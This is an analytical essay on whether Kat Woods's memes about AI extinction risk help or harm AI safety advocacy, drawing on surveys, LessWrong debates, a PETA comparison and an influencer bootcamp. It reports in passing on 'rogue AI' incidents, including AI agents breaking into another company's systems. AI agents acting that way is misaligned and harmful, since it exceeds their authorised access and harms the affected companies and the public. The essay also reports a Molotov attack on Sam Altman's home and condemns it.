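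The strongest of these studies also used the material most like a social-media post. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments in which 10,800 participants saw news headlines about catastrophic risks, present-day harms or benefits of AI. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not make them less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more throughout. So a single line of text can shift an answer on a survey, and the common objection that talking about extinction distracts from immediate harms looks weak.

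That last result fits the argument of *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper written with the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety. The paper cites films such as *The Day After*, a 1983 drama about nuclear war, as evidence that popular media can mobilise the public. But it also argues that messages about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. It recommends starting with nearer harms such as lost jobs. Its argument about extinction messages is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding, because a headline can make someone worry during a survey without leading them to protest.

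None of these studies tests jokes. Humour could help, because readers enjoying a joke may not bother to argue with it, but it could also give them an excuse to dismiss the point as only a joke. *All Joking Aside* (Nabi, Moyer-Gusé and Byrne, 2007) found signs of both effects in an experiment with comedy about social issues. Extinction is harder to joke about than most subjects, and it is unknown which effect is stronger for AI risk.

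No published experiment appears to test Woods's posts either. A useful one would show some people a Woods meme, others the same argument in plain prose and others an unrelated meme, and question them all again a few weeks later. It should also measure what participants think other people believe about AI. Woods hopes the posts will show worried people that they are in the majority, and a meme could do that without changing anyone's own opinion.

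### Did memes cause the shift in opinion?

Public awareness of existential risk from AI has risen quickly during Woods's campaign. The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and counts anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers as aware. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports awareness of 7% in December 2022, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey in 2026. With samples of about 300, each figure could be off by several points, but sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

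The timing of the rise in awareness does little to support the case for memes. Woods was already campaigning in 2024, and awareness rose faster in 2026 than in the two years before. The Observatory attributes this to rapid AI progress and a summer of heavily covered incidents with rogue AI. People who saw news of AI agents breaking into another company's systems could recognize the problem without memes.

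Much more prominent people and groups than Woods also called for AI development to slow or stop. Amodei wrote in September that "we must slow the pace" of improvement in AI models (McKay, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of*). Team Human says that creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them support *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, its petition for a global slowdown through international agreements. In December, Senator Bernie Sanders asked Congress for a temporary halt to advanced AI development. *Why does Bernie Sanders call for a pause on AI development?* (Millonte, 2026) reports that he was worried about the consequences for American workers. Memes about extinction did little to cause the fears about jobs and cyberattacks that Transformer links to the public's anger at AI.

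Worry about AI could even be making the memes popular. If the news makes people worry, they will like and share more memes about AI risk, and the memes' rising popularity will look like the cause of the worry.

Memes may still have contributed indirectly. In a comment on *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy*, a campaigner who has placed articles in Time noted that journalists use X too, and argued that online outreach, including memes, does more good than harm. A post with a small audience could matter if a reporter saw it and wrote a story. Asking reporters or new PauseAI members where they first came across the idea could test this. Abramovitch did something similar when he asked around about AI safety YouTubers, and three people told him they work in the field because of Miles's videos. The sample is tiny and they may misremember, but there is no comparable evidence for Woods.

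## Do memes help or harm the case for AI safety?

*Everywhere I Look, I See Kat Woods*, a LessWrong post by just_browsing, is the most direct attack on Woods's memes, though just_browsing shares Woods's concern about AI. The post criticized the memes' content and tone, as well as Woods's conduct on Reddit. Searches did not find its date or score, but readers seem to have received it poorly. just_browsing later explained that the post was partly venting and partly a sincere question about whether the memes do more good than harm, and admitted that the venting had "landed with absolutely nobody here".

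just_browsing called the posts "engagement bait" that tried to convince readers rather than make them smarter, and that conveyed feelings rather than facts. In a long reply, seed objected that this holds Woods to the wrong standard. LessWrong's preference for explanation suits a forum that exists to help people reason better, but AI safety exists to stop companies from deploying unsafe AI, and most of the world thinks persuasion is a perfectly acceptable way to get things done. seed added that feelings can move people to act, and that people often feel better when they know others share theirs. That is close to Woods's own reason for wanting worried people to like and share posts.

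This answers the charge that Woods broke a norm. But just_browsing also thinks the memes mislead people by making objections to AI x-risk look easy to answer, when many thoughtful people have studied the question and found it hard. seed agrees that using feelings to push people's beliefs away from the facts is wrong, so accuracy matters by seed's standard too.

Even if each post fairly debunks a bad argument, as seed thinks many do, a collection of them can still mislead. Suppose there are twenty common objections to x-risk, fifteen weak and five serious, and a feed answers only the weak ones. Its memes could all be accurate, and a regular reader would still think there are no serious objections. Nobody seems to have checked which objections Woods's memes address, so it is unclear how heavily they favor the weak ones.

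The disagreement about tone is harder to settle. just_browsing says the memes aren't funny, and that if they were, the post would have praised Woods for being everywhere. seed found them funny, and said just_browsing could have run an internet survey or asked Woods privately. seed is right that just_browsing offered no evidence beyond personal feelings, but had no data on the memes either. seed also called the post "concern trolling", which means pretending to share a cause's aims to undermine it. That seems unfair to someone who accepts the facts behind the memes and gave specific reasons for disliking them.

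just_browsing's complaint about conduct is largely about how much Woods posts and where. seed took no position on this and allowed that the memes might be out of place in some subreddits. In a separate LessWrong question, just_browsing had described why loud activists can be a problem for a movement. The activist gets the attention while everyone else in the movement shares the damage to its reputation, so individuals have a reason to be more provocative than the group would like. But just_browsing was unsure how much harm this does outside elections, and noted that a movement with no extreme voices might make no progress.

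None of the posts on Woods's LessWrong account up to October 2025 answers just_browsing, and searches found no reply elsewhere. The closest is a comment on Woods's LessWrong profile, probably by Woods, though the profile also shows other people's remarks. The commenter argues that people in EA and AI safety who care about status worry too much about downside risks, especially since the collapse of FTX, because caution earns them respect and funding. Both accounts of the incentives could be right. If people gain from being loud on Reddit and from being careful in EA, neither behavior is good evidence of what actually helps.

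### The PETA comparison

just_browsing compared Woods's memes to those of PETA, an animal rights group known for provocative publicity. just_browsing went vegan because of essays by Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, and videos of farms grinding up male chicks. PETA had nothing to do with it, and most people, according to just_browsing, find its memes cringeworthy. just_browsing worries that bad enough memes could similarly stop people from taking AI safety seriously, and mentions Pepsi and Wendy's commercials that drew a backlash. Companies may survive this more easily than causes do. Someone who groans at a Wendy's commercial can still want a burger, but a campaign about AI needs people to believe what it tells them.

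seed replied that PETA's goal is to protect animals, not to be popular, and quoted the group's list of its own victories. According to PETA, more than a dozen companies gave up the forced swim test, in which experimenters drop small animals into water they cannot climb out of. More than 100 major brands banned angora, and Ringling Bros. circus stopped using animals after 36 years of protests. seed concluded that what PETA does works.

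PETA may be taking credit for changes that would have happened anyway. Even if it deserves all the credit, its list of victories provides very little evidence about memes. PETA attributes its victory over McDonald's to two years of negotiations and more than 400 demonstrations, and dates it to 1995, ten years before Reddit was founded. It attributes others to undercover investigations and lawsuits. In most of these cases, PETA wanted a particular company to do a particular thing, and the company could end the bad publicity by agreeing. A meme that rebuts a bad argument about AI doesn't put that kind of pressure on anyone.

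The list does show that a group many people find annoying can still win concessions. just_browsing grants that PETA seems to have helped get vegetarian food into fast-food restaurants but suspects that it also turned people against vegetarianism. Both could be true, because a company may give in to campaigners its customers dislike. An AI pause would probably need a law, though, and politicians care more than companies do about whether voters like the people asking for it.

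just_browsing's own experience is also weaker evidence than it first appears. They admit to being "out of distribution", meaning unlike the typical person PETA wants to reach, and Woods's memes have not made them any less worried about AI. The person just_browsing should be worried about is someone who first hears of AI x-risk from a bad meme and never takes it seriously again. Such people may well exist, but neither just_browsing nor seed produced one.

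Animal advocates have looked for better evidence on what changes minds. Harris (2021), in *Effective strategies for changing public opinion*, reviewed research on social movements and found that direct attempts to change attitudes tend to have small effects. Faunalytics' *The Challenges Of Changing Public Opinion*, a summary for animal advocates, adds that the effects usually last only days or weeks and that some approaches backfire. If memes are similar, one post probably does little good or harm, and Woods would have to keep repeating the message for any effect to last, but the repetition is a large part of what annoyed just_browsing.

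### Whom can a meme persuade?

*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, by the LessWrong writer Thane Ruthenis, used the same review to argue that advocates were talking to the wrong people. Ruthenis distinguishes persuasion, which changes what someone believes, from framing, which changes how much weight they give to what they already believe. For example, an advocate might use persuasion with a shop assistant, telling them that developers cannot read an AI's goals. An engineer already knows that, so the advocate might use framing instead and ask whether the engineer would approve a bridge they understood equally badly.

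According to Ruthenis, persuasion works badly on people who know a lot about a subject, while framing works better the more they know. Persuasion is also most effective the first time. Someone who hears a bad argument that AI poses an existential risk and rejects it now knows a little about the subject and has a reply ready, which makes the next advocate's job harder. This is the best theoretical reason to worry about bad memes.

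In early 2025, Ruthenis thought that AI researchers, American officials and very online people had mostly made up their minds, so advocates should turn to the general public through newspapers, podcasts and comedians. One commenter disagreed about the researchers, saying they had seen researchers change their views all the time as evidence comes in.

If Ruthenis is right, persuasion should work best on newcomers, but Woods's typical meme tries to persuade by joking about an objection to AI x-risk, which is of little use to someone who has never heard the objection. Nonlinear also aims some of its outreach at people who work in machine learning, and for them Ruthenis would use framing instead of persuasion. An advocate could tell them that the current way of building AI is a "sucker's game" that will get everyone killed, and that ambitious people should look for another way to get the benefits.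 Ruthenis expects most attempts at this to go badly too.

Ruthenis cites the AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes account as an example of what not to do, because it constantly calls AI models "shoggoths" (monsters from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories) without explaining why. Anyone who gets the joke is probably already an insider. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the AI safety non-profit Palisade Research, told an audience of content creators in Berkeley that strangers in bars and airports usually want to hear more when he drops the jargon and says "I think we might all die". Woods could use the same plain language, but Ladish can also answer follow-up questions because he is talking to people in person.

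Ruthenis also objected to PauseAI's protests. He thought that the public knew too little about AI for the protests to set off a cascade, in which each crowd encourages people who would not have come on their own. Suppose 30 people will protest whether or not others do, 50 more will join once they have seen a crowd of 30, and another 200 will join once they have seen a crowd of 80. Attendance then goes from 30 to 80 to 280. If the 50 need to see a crowd of 40 first, attendance stays at 30. Ruthenis thought that early protests would just make the cause look fringe. His objection also applies to Woods's hope of making a worried majority visible.

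Liking a post takes much less courage than joining a protest, so a cascade of likes should be easier to start, but it may stop at likes. A PauseAI organiser said the San Francisco protests consistently drew 25 to 40 people, and a bigger protest in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred at most, according to Transformer. Ruthenis's objection has nevertheless weakened since early 2025, because far more of the public now knows about AI x-risk.

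The organiser called the fear of a backlash "baseless" but acknowledged that there was no good dataset on whether such protests help. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory judged online outreach, including memes, "firmly net positive". He said that some tweets and podcast interviews about AI x-risk get millions of views, too many for the audience to be a bubble. Yet his main advice, to put famous AI professors in media that people trust, does not favour memes, and neither does his finding that longer items have more effect.

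The most useful reply came from a PauseAI volunteer who had handed out flyers to strangers. The volunteer roughly estimated that a quarter to a half of people are open to the idea of x-risk, and said that most of the others don't argue with it but pay more attention when the subject changes to unemployment, military AI or deepfakes. This evidence is informal, and people who dislike the message may walk past without responding. Still, it suggests that talk of extinction fails to interest people more often than it turns them against the cause, which fits the argument in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* for starting with nearer harms.

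Anton Leicht, a commentator whom Transformer interviewed, opposes building a popular movement at all. He thinks AI safety's main strengths are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run campaign could lose both. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, replies to such warnings with results from ControlAI. In a little over a year, the group briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign, which openly discusses extinction. This is good evidence that politicians will tolerate plain talk about existential risk, but much weaker evidence for memes, because lawmakers can ask questions at a briefing.

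### An influencer bootcamp

The organisers of Plz Don't Kill Us, a month-long bootcamp in Berkeley in July 2026, took informality much further than Woods has. According to Transformer, nearly 60 content creators lived there rent-free, but each had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day or leave. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the best-known organisations working on AI x-risk, paid part of the cost. The website was in rainbow Comic Sans, and the application form included a deliberately crude question about sex to put off people who would be shocked by the other participants. Some people worried about AI begged the organisers to remove the question, but they refused.

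The organisers also told participants they did not have to post about AI, hoping that creators with loyal audiences might later bring it up because they cared about it. Tyler Alterman, a participant who used to work in EA, said many effective altruists alienate people by turning into a "cause zombie". Woods is open to the same criticism on Reddit, where someone who knows nothing else about Woods may see meme after meme on a single subject.

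One bootcamp participant's TikTok video correcting false claims about how much water data centres use got more than 6 million views and 800,000 likes. Andy Masley's influential Substack essay on the same subject got 452 likes. Likes on the two platforms are not really comparable, but a gap this large still favours short, informal posts. However, the video defended AI against a popular complaint, so its success doesn't show whether warnings do equally well. The bootcamp's most-viewed video was a joke about texting an ex-boyfriend, and most participants never went viral.

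During the bootcamp, Avalon Warren, who has 1.3 million followers and had mostly posted about hair, makeup and fashion, posted about the Hugging Face breach. This was the result closest to what the organisers wanted. A survey of those followers would be needed to find out whether they learned anything from it or were just puzzled by the change of subject.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the scene around the bootcamp a "lifestyle grift" paid for with "unaccountable dark money". One participant cheerfully agreed that the programme met the technical definition of astroturfing, manufacturing a campaign that looks spontaneous. The charge of astroturfing doesn't fit Woods very well, who posts under their own name and openly runs an AI safety organisation.

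CJ the X, a video essayist who mentored the participants, thought the bigger problem was that the organisers avoided moral arguments and had no enemy to point to. CJ expected that, without those, the organisers would reach only people who already agreed. CJ wants AI safety advocates to let angry people tell the story in their own way, even if they get some of it wrong, while just_browsing wants advocates to be more careful and admit more doubt. Woods would struggle to satisfy both, and a meme has little room for either a moral argument or a list of caveats.

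### Rhetoric and violence

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found in his backpack a manifesto listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. According to Transformer, he had written about existential risk online and posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group over about two years. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among the industry figures who blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers".

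The accusation isn't absurd, because someone who believes that a company is about to kill everyone could decide that burning down its offices is the lesser evil. But violence would be the lesser evil only if it worked, and killing one executive would not stop OpenAI, let alone its rivals in America and China. It would probably make governments less willing to listen to anyone asking for a pause. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns" the attack and that violence is contrary to everything it stands for.

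Transformer compares AI safety to the climate movement, which warned the public of catastrophe for decades without causing the violence against oil executives that one might expect. It attributes this to political organising, which gives frightened people something better to do. The comparison is reassuring but imperfect, because few climate campaigners say that a handful of identifiable people may kill everyone within years.

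Some rhetoric is reckless. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to go to the labs and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. Listeners couldn't have known that, and short clips and memes are especially easy to misread because people share them without context.

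Most of the jokes about the attack came from people outside AI safety. Reddit and Instagram users made light of it or cheered, much as others had celebrated the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in 2024. Much of that hostility is towards billionaires and corporations, and it would exist without memes about extinction.

Searches found no source that connects Woods or their posts to the attack or the suspect. Woods asks for regulation and recommends phoning politicians, which is the sort of outlet Transformer refers to. The memes would be safer, and probably more useful, if more of them included that request, because a reader who learns only that everyone may die has to work out alone what to do.
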